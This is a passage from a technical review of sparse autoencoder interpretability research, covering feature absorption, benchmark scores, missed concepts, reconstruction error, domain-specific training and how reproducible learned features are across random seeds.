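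However, first letters may be unusually prone to absorption. A token always starts with the same letter, so a latent for a particular word represents a special case of a first-letter feature. Few concepts have so many special cases that always imply them. So although the study shows that absorption happens in real SAEs, its rates may not carry over to concepts such as "harmful intent".

### Absorption in SAEBench

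Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the first-letter test part of a standard benchmark, SAEBench, which scores SAEs on eight measures, including reconstruction, the quality of automatic labels and absorption. They used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types.

Their version of the absorption test replaces ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. It multiplies each latent's value by the overlap between its decoder direction and the letter's probe, which gives the latent's contribution to the letter. If the main latents supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains, the score for that word is

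A ÷ (A + M)

where M is the contribution of the main latents and A is the contribution of the other latents that point towards the letter. Words for which the main latents supply enough score 0, and the SAE's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

For example, suppose an activation contains 10 units of the S direction, of which the main S latent supplies 2 and other latents supply 6. The other latents supply 6 of the 8 units, so the score is 0.75. The original absorption rate would not count this word because the main latent fired. If the main latent does not fire and other latents supply the S direction instead, the word scores 1. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example where this happens for three of ten words, so the overall score is 30%.

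The new score detects partial and shared absorption, but it may overcount. With the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list, any other latent with a positive contribution counts towards A, however small its overlap with the probe, so many chance overlaps could add up. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter version that counts at most three latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1. Latent 1085, the clearest example of absorption in the original study, would only just qualify. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the settings match.

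That paper also reports a score for full absorption, which requires the main latents to be essentially inactive and one other latent to account for at least 40% of the letter's direction. It applies both scores to letters and families of concepts in GPT-2.

In SAEBench, too, absorption was worse when L0 was lower. It also got worse for every type of SAE as the width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The increase was small only for Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first few latents can reconstruct the activation without the rest. The older ReLU design, with an L1 penalty, had the worst absorption. Karvonen and colleagues trained all widths on the same amount of text, so the widest SAEs may have needed more training. But the Gemma Scope SAEs show the same trend from 16,000 to 1 million latents, on both 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models.

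Over the same range of widths, reconstruction and automatic labelling scores improved. Someone choosing an SAE by these two measures would therefore pick a wide one, which would have more absorption. The ranking of SAE types also depends on the measure. Matryoshka SAEs were best on absorption but worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at reconstruction for a given L0.

SAEBench also has two tests of whether SAEs keep different concepts apart. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, because they always occurred together in its training data. The test ablates the latents most related to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. Most SAE types did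 worse on SCR as they got wider. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting or absorption could be the cause.

Later work casts doubt on these two tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran them on SAEs at different stages of training. When the tests ablated 500 latents, scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. TPP was also very noisy with fewer latents. With 50, its average score on one SAE was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. SCR and TPP are therefore weak evidence that wider SAEs mix concepts more. Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure rather than measure overall quality.

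### Missed cases without a list of concepts

The first-letter test covers 26 concepts, while a large SAE can have a million or more latents. The sensitivity test from Tian and colleagues can cover far more latents because it doesn't need labelled concepts. For each latent, the test uses 15 activating passages and 10 new ones that a language model writes to resemble them.

The model that writes the passages never sees a label for the latent, so a bad label shouldn't cause a low score. In early trials, adding automatic labels made the passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the labels were often too broad.

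Tian and colleagues applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million latents. Of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on no more than a fifth. Most latents that looked interpretable were therefore also fairly reliable, but the exceptions were hard to identify from their interpretability scores, which had a correlation of only 0.24 with sensitivity.

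Poorly written passages account for few of the misses. When a passage failed to activate a latent, human raters still judged it indistinguishable from the latent's original examples 79% of the time, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million. It rose with L0. Absorption is also worse in wider SAEs and at lower L0, and is probably part of the cause, but this test counts every miss regardless of its cause. Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they got wider, even though their absorption scores barely changed, which suggests that absorption is not the whole explanation.

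The real averages may be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. This removed 51% of the latents they sampled at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million, so the results describe mostly common and simple latents. Ten new passages are also too few to reveal a narrow gap, such as a single missing word.

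### Measuring hedging

A spelling test can't easily detect hedging, because a latent with a little of another feature mixed in may still fire on the right words. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues instead looked at what happens when an SAE is given more latents. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one.

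They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made a copy with 64 extra latents. They then trained both versions on the same further 250 million tokens, so that any systematic difference between them would come from the extra latents. For each old latent, they calculated d, the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is the average over all old latents of

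(length of d within the space spanned by the 64 new directions) − (length of d within the space spanned by 64 random directions)

The second term removes the overlap expected by chance, so a value above zero indicates hedging. The measure uses decoder directions because adding a child's latent can cause absorption in the parent's encoder but leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging on Gemma-2-2B at SAE widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging fell as SAEs got wider and was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, but every SAE showed some. L0 and layer affected it much less than width did. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model.

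Hedging degree may fall with width partly because of how it is measured. Adding 64 latents makes an SAE of width 128 50% larger, but one of width 65,536 only 0.1% larger. In the wide SAE, most old latents are unrelated to any of the new ones, so the average would be low even if many old latents contained other features that still had no latent. A low hedging degree therefore doesn't show that a wide SAE is nearly free of hedging.

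In a smaller experiment, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE of width 8,192, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The "rel" latent had apparently included some of the style-sheet feature until that feature got its own latent.

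### No width gives basic units

Wider SAEs have more absorption and less hedging, which raises the question of whether some width balances the two and recovers the model's real features. Leask and colleagues tested whether any SAE finds canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness with SAE stitching, a method that moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it is a novel latent, which supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, it is a reconstruction latent, and the smaller SAE now counts information it already represented twice. A reconstruction latent can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE but shouldn't be added to them.

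Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and treated latents with a similarity below 0.7 as novel. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, they used a cut-off of 0.4. These cut-offs predict the effect on reconstruction error well but not perfectly.

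In Leask and colleagues' second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in the smallest. Adding these to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error rose from 2.70 when this latent was inactive to 3.29 when it was active, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, so ordinary variation between training runs can't explain most of the unmatched latents.

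Adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones turned a small SAE into a larger one step by step, from 768 latents up to 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, but swapping similar ones usually lowered it, because the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents.

Some of this saving comes from splitting, but some latents in the larger SAE resembled several unrelated latents in the smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and two of them fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so only one fires. This lowers L0, but "blue square" is less basic than "blue" and "square".

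To see whether large SAEs do this in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

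Absorption would produce the capital E. If the Einstein latent fires in place of a general latent for words starting with E, its direction has to include that letter, just as the direction for "short" included S.

To check that a latent's meta-latents make sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of them and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's performance fell only slightly. Many latents in the large SAE are therefore approximately combinations of latents in a small one.

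But the combinations are only approximate. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, and the remainder could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A meta-SAE can also split a direction that the model uses as a unit. If Gemma or GPT-2 has a single feature for Einstein, that feature might point partly towards "scientist" because the model treats Einstein and other scientists alike in many contexts. Since a meta-SAE is an SAE, its latents may also have the same faults as those of other SAEs.

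The evidence that SAE latents are incomplete is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are divisible. Small SAEs clearly miss information that larger ones contain. Leask and colleagues didn't test the largest SAEs, which have many millions of latents, but greater width would probably produce more combined latents as well as new ones. They conclude that no single width gives canonical units, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. Their tests on eight labelled datasets support this advice, because the accuracy of the best single latent didn't rise or fall steadily with width, and the pattern differed between datasets.

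## Concepts that dictionaries leave out

Comparing SAEs can show that a small one lacks something a larger one has, but not what the largest one lacks. To find that out, researchers need a list of concepts from another source and evidence that the language model represents them. They can then look for a latent that matches each concept.

### The London boroughs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

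To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described each latent based on the text that activated it. A person then judged whether the concept, or part of it, was the most important thing in the description. A description of mid-century physicists that mentioned Feynman only as an example would not count, but one of mid-century physicists and "especially" Feynman would barely qualify.

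This procedure can miss a borough's latent if five others fire more strongly or if the latent's description is poor. It can also accept a latent that fires on only a few mentions of the borough, so the 60% doesn't measure recall.

An SAE can also represent a concept through a combination of latents rather than a single dedicated one. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could specify together, one for large non-capital cities and one for New York State. Someone searching for a single New York City latent would miss this representation.

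Some of the extra latents in the largest SAE split concepts that a smaller SAE already covered. The 1-million-latent SAE had one latent for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven narrower ones. The largest SAE still lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs, and about 65% of its latents were dead.

### Frequency and dictionary size

The more often a concept appeared in the data, the more likely it was to have a latent. Templeton and colleagues tested this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that were common in this text almost always had a latent, while elements that were rare or absent did not.

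For each SAE, they found the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent. It was similar across the four categories and always slightly below this value:

1 ÷ number of live latents

The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so a borough had an even chance of having a latent if it was mentioned slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. A borough mentioned once in 3 million tokens would probably have a latent, and one mentioned once in 50 million probably would not. An SAE would need about 50 million live latents to have an even chance of including the rarer borough. If only 35% of its latents were live, as in the largest one here, it would need about 140 million in total.

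By the same rule, an SAE needs about a billion live latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Rarer concepts also require more training text. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, one that is ten times rarer requires ten times as much text.

The rule is a correlation, and the SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's own. Rare concepts might therefore lack latents because Claude represents them less well, rather than because the SAE saw too few examples. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data, where the first explanation cannot apply, and still found that SAEs favoured frequent features and missed most of the others.

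Wider SAEs are also more likely to match a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with labelled concepts in images and found that even an untrained SAE scored higher as its width rose from 128 to 4,096. Chance matches are less of a problem in the borough check, where a person had to confirm each match from a description, but any automatic count of covered concepts needs to be compared with the same count for an untrained SAE.

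### Names in GPT-2

Claude's ability to list the boroughs doesn't prove that its middle layer has a separate feature for each one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025; first appeared in 2024) avoided this problem in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by choosing concepts that a model demonstrably uses.

Their main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small usually answers "Mary". Earlier research had traced the attention heads responsible and found that three attributes matter: the recipient's name (Mary), the giver's name (John) and which of the two comes first.

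Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is

(average activation when the recipient is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

Each reconstruction of an activation added three vectors, one for each attribute, to the average activation. These reconstructions preserved the information the model needed for the task. Swapping Mary's vector for another name's changed the recipient in the model's internal representation and left the other attributes mostly unchanged. So the attributes are present in a simple linear form that an SAE could in principle find.

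The researchers then trained some SAEs on prompts from this task and others on general web text, and compared both with the supervised dictionary. The SAEs' latents didn't have to match the supervised vectors if they could do the same job. In the main test, the researchers edited an attribute by removing one latent and adding another, then checked whether the model predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a prompt that had the new attribute.

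SAEs with an L1 penalty were much worse at this than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on the task's prompts. Those trained on web text did worse still, and their reconstructions also lost information that the task needs. Two newer designs, TopK SAEs and gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly), came close to the supervised dictionary when trained on the task's prompts. Both did best when the researchers could pick the most effective latents for each edit, regardless of what those latents seemed to represent.

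This is a good result for SAEs, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The prompts followed a few fixed templates, and the TopK SAEs used three latents per activation, exactly the number of attributes. Makelov and colleagues also tested TopK SAEs trained on a small model's general training data, a collection of simple stories. Changing as many as eight of those SAEs' latents had less effect than changing the supervised vectors.

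#### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues also found two faults in the SAEs trained on the task's own prompts. One is occlusion, where an SAE learns latents for one attribute but misses a slightly weaker one in the same activations. This happened in one attention head's queries, the vectors it uses to select which tokens to attend to. Removing either the recipient's name or the giver's name from the queries had about the same effect on the model's output, so both mattered.

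The SAE with the best of 16 combinations of width and sparsity penalty had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of recipients' names but only 10% of givers' names. Rarity can't explain this difference, since every prompt has both a recipient and a giver. Making the SAE eight times wider at the same penalty only raised the share for givers' names from 5% to 10%.

The supervised vectors for recipients were slightly longer than those for givers, which suggested that the stronger attribute was preventing the SAEs from learning the weaker one. To test this, Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the recipients' vectors from the activations and retrained the SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more givers' names the SAEs found. A toy model with vectors of similar lengths behaved similarly.

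In over-splitting, the SAE divides one simple attribute among many latents. For example, the SAEs often used ten or more latents to represent which name comes first, an attribute with only two possible values. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning, and the sets barely overlapped. Similar latents appeared when the researchers changed the random starting point or the training prompts, so overfitting is probably not the whole explanation.

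A toy model suggests that the loss itself encourages over-splitting. When the activations formed two round clouds of points, an SAE with many suitably placed random latents had a lower loss than one with a single latent for each cloud, for any L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. Over-splitting therefore uses up latents that could have represented missing concepts, such as the givers' names. Makelov and colleagues note, however, that it may not be an error if the two-valued attribute isn't part of the sparsest description of the model's activations.

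### What the reconstruction error contains

Checking concepts one by one finds only the omissions that somebody thought to look for. Researchers can use reconstruction error to estimate how much a dictionary leaves out without first listing the concepts it should contain.

Suppose an activation is 3p + 2c, where p and c are perpendicular directions, and the SAE has a latent for p but none for c. The SAE returns 3p, so the error is 2c. Projecting the activation onto c also gives 2c, so a linear function of the activation can predict this error. Errors caused by a latent just missing its threshold are harder to predict this way, since they depend on which latents fired.

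In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Engels, Smith and Tegmark used this idea to study public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error and tested it on held-out activations. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for wider SAEs, as expected if wider SAEs had learned some of the missing features. SAE reconstructions also tend to be slightly shorter vectors than the original activations, but this explained only part of what the map predicted.

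For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 held near 60, they found that the share of variance an SAE of width W leaves unexplained is roughly

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The share left after adding the linear prediction stayed near 0.122 at every width. Putting the two together gives the following breakdown, in percentage points of the activations' variance:

| Width | Total unexplained | Recoverable with more width | Linear error that persists | Nonlinear error |
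|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Unlimited | 18.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

Engels and colleagues interpret the part of the unexplained variance that shrinks with width as features the SAE has not yet learned. If the trend continues, even an infinitely wide SAE would leave almost a fifth of the variance unexplained. Templeton and colleagues suggested in May 2024 that larger SAEs might be able to extract the features theirs had missed, but this trend suggests that greater width may not be enough.

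The contents of the nonlinear error are less clear. Replacing the encoder with a stronger search algorithm barely reduced this error, so poor encoding is probably not the main cause. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, but they are too small to show that it contains none. Each part worsens the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

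The persistent nonlinear error appeared only in the middle layers. In the other layers tested, it fell somewhat as SAEs got wider, though there were few SAEs to compare.

A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that little is missing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But about 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. They left 33% of the variance in the remaining directions unexplained.

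Published estimates of missing content may also measure different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that some give the share of an activation's variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, while others give the share of a model's traced computation that passes through SAE errors. The two measures can't be compared directly.

### Telling the causes apart

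A concept can lack a latent for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Before looking for the cause, a researcher should check that the activations contain the concept, usually with a linear probe. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and it reached an F1 of 0.998 on its training data. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with a TopK SAE and 0.752 with a ReLU SAE. The comparison favours the classifier because it had more supervision, but the classifier's score shows that the activations contained the classes.

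The following tests can then help to separate the causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is rare everywhere | Compare similar concepts with different frequencies | The common ones have latents |
| The training text was unsuitable | Retrain at the same width on text from the intended use | A latent appears, and the concept is common in that text |
| The SAE is too narrow | Retrain a wider SAE on the same text | A latent appears |
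| The concept accounts for little variance | Weaken stronger concepts in the same activations and retrain | A latent appears |
| The concept has a curved form | Look for groups of latents that cover different parts of it | The group tracks the concept, but no single latent does |
| The model has no single unit for the concept | Shift activations along the probe's direction | The model doesn't behave as if the concept had changed |

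The first three causes are closely related. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, an SAE would need about four times as many live latents as their largest one had to include the borough mentioned once in 50 million tokens. If the rule depends on how often a concept appears in the SAE's training text, making the borough four times as common in that text should work as well as adding the latents.

Low variance is a separate problem. The givers' names were in every prompt, but their signal was slightly weaker than that of the recipients' names. Cui and colleagues showed theoretically that interference can also hide a feature. The more features it overlaps with, the more an SAE shrinks it.

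For curved concepts, Bhalla and colleagues look for latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another. They fit an Ising model, originally a physics model of interacting magnets, to the latents' on-off patterns. On artificial data, this recovered the group of latents for each known shape without labels. It is less reliable on real language models, where one latent may respond to parts of several concepts. When the method works, it shows that the SAE has kept a concept that seemed to be missing.

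The last cause is the hardest to establish, because a probe can succeed by combining many features that accompany the concept without representing it. Reasoning may be an example. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers text in which reasoning often comes with a simple cue, such as the word "wait". The sparsity penalty is small for representing the cue with one latent, but large for representing the rest of the reasoning, which is spread over many directions. The SAE may then have a latent that seems to represent reasoning but mostly detects "wait". This argument concerns an idealised form of sparse coding rather than full SAE training, so it only shows how such a latent could arise.

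### Training on narrower text

If the choice of text causes some omissions, an SAE trained on a narrower subject should find concepts that a general one of the same width misses. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested this with physics in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with an SAE of width 16,384 trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They searched the same collection for passages similar to a physics sample of about 9,200 tokens, then trained the SAE further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they trained another copy further on the whole collection.

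Both SAEs had the same width and used text from the same source, so only the mix of text differed. The physics SAE's reconstructions preserved more of the language model's ability to predict physics text. Its latents also covered more rare physics words. Muhamed and colleagues counted a word as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promoted most strongly. Coverage is only a rough sign that the SAE has learned a concept, because a latent can promote a word without detecting what it refers to.

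They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. With t = 2, this formula gives about 2.7, and as t grows, it approaches 3, the worst loss. Training with a large t therefore pushes the SAE to improve on the examples with the highest loss, which often include rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues report that this training improved recall but made the latents less precise.

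Specialised SAEs also helped with a task like SAEBench's spurious correlation test. Muhamed and colleagues took a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, ablated latents related to gender, and tested it on men and women in both professions. With specialised SAEs, the classifier's accuracy on the group it classified worst rose by 12.5%. They used labelled examples from all four groups to choose how many latents to remove, so a user without such labels would probably see a smaller improvement.

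Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept a general SAE unchanged and trained a second one on its errors. The second SAE had only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. The general SAE, trained for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages, explained 72% of the variance on general text but only 46% on Russian text. Adding the second SAE raised the Russian figure to 73%. The figure rose from 57% to 72% for chemistry and from 69% to 77% for United Nations debates. Performance on general text changed by less than 1%.

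This method adds latents as well as new text, so it doesn't isolate the cause. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating it. Further training on United Nations debates, with no added latents, brought the original SAE to 85% of variance explained on the debates, but reduced the figure for general text from 72% to 52%. The SAE had enough latents to represent the debates well, but not enough to cover everything else at the same time.

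In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 clinical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0 tested, and inserting their reconstructions into the language model did less damage to its predictions.

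O'Neill and colleagues' examples from the medical SAEs include latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur, and hair cells in the ear. Their examples from Gemma Scope include latents for "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". The contrast is suggestive, but they chose the examples themselves, and the two SAEs in their interpretability comparison had different widths. They also didn't check the latents against an independent list of medical concepts, so nobody knows how many concepts the medical SAEs still miss. Their conclusion that a reasonably sized SAE can learn every feature it needs for a field therefore goes beyond the evidence.

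Some of the improvement may come from the format of the text. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples were multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and the researchers gave all the examples the same layout. Muhamed and colleagues had found that repeated training on their small physics sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics questions in another format. A medical SAE might likewise do worse on doctors' notes than on exam questions.

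Even so, the change in the errors suggests that unsuitable training text caused some of the omissions. O'Neill and colleagues repeated Engels and colleagues' analysis and found that a linear map could predict less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's. The medical SAEs had apparently learned some of the linear features that the general ones missed. The remaining error was smaller, but a larger share of it was nonlinear, so training on suitable text may leave much of the nonlinear error in place.

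## What repeated training and random controls show

The concepts an SAE finds depend on the text it is trained on and on its random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. If the latents reflected only the language model, the seed shouldn't matter. To see how much chance contributes, researchers have trained the same SAE many times with different seeds. They have also replaced parts of the SAE, or the whole language model, with random numbers.

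### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The SAEs differed only in their random seed; they had the same design and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE might correspond to latent 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent a different partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7, and called the rest orphans.

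The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Leask and colleagues had found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, but those SAEs were narrower and used the older ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs. Overlap fell as they increased the width or k, and rose with longer training.

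*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. This test was looser because it compared only decoder directions. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. In an L1 SAE with a similar L0, 81% of latents were this stable and only 0.3% were this unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

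More data makes dictionaries more reproducible, but benchmark scores may not show when they have stopped changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the one trained on 500 million on reconstruction and k-sparse probing. These runs probably had the same starting weights, since in two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. Runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

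Extra data doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs and argue that high consistency is achievable. But the average could be 0.80 even with many orphans, for example if 70% of latents had a similarity of 0.97 and the other 30% had 0.40.

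### Which latents recur

Latents that fire rarely are less likely to recur, although Paulo and Belrose also found many orphans that fired often. In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%.

Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Automatic labels for unstable latents more often described spelling, capitals or punctuation. "Substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

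Unstable latents also contribute less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of stable or unstable latents to zero, using four times as many latents in the unstable groups to compensate for how rarely they fire. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

So the seed matters less than the raw counts suggest for reconstructing activations, but it matters more for finding rare concepts, because an orphan can be interpretable. One of Paulo and Belrose's orphans fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, so that partner would have given someone who trained only the second SAE no sign of the orphan's concept.

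Recurrence doesn't prove that a latent is right, either. If the loss favours a misdrawn boundary, every seed may lead to the same mistake. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable in these experiments, but they also had the worst absorption in SAEBench. Repeated training can therefore identify latents that depend on chance, but not errors the training method makes every time.

### When a sparse code is unique

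There are two possible reasons why different seeds produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. The other possibility is that several dictionaries fit the data equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. In that case, even perfect training could produce any of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that non-identifiability is a deeper problem than ordinary variation between runs, because standard statistical corrections don't solve it.

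*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs with unlimited data would produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same latent values for each activation, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

It is easiest to start with a fixed dictionary. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active latents, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. If no 2k directions can cancel out like this, every code with at most k active latents must be unique. The smallest number of directions that can cancel out is the dictionary's spark, so the condition is

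spark > 2k

as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains. In two dimensions, some combination of any three directions adds up to zero, so the spark is at most 3 and the condition can hold only for k = 1. For example, take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 0.8) equals 1.2 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. It also equals 0.6 times the first plus 1 times the third. Both codes have two active latents.

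The problem is harder for real SAEs because their reconstructions are only approximate. Two unit directions with a cosine similarity of 0.995 differ by a vector of length 0.1, so replacing one latent with the other at the same value changes the reconstruction by only a tenth of that value. The more similar two directions are, the less the reconstruction error depends on which latent fires.

The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring the squared length of a reconstruction to stay close to the squared length of its code, for every sufficiently sparse code. A code with 1 for the first of these latents and −1 for the second has a squared length of 2, but its reconstruction has a squared length of 0.01, so the dictionary falls far short of the requirement. Nelson and colleagues prove that a dictionary can be perfectly stable and still allow two equally accurate encoders that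 activate different latents. The proof does not show that trained SAEs usually have such dictionaries.

The problem gets worse when the dictionary must also be learned. Suppose the data are three activations, (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1). Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

| Activation | Latent values with A | Latent values with B |
|---|---|---|
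| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.4 and 0.2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2.6 and 1.8 |

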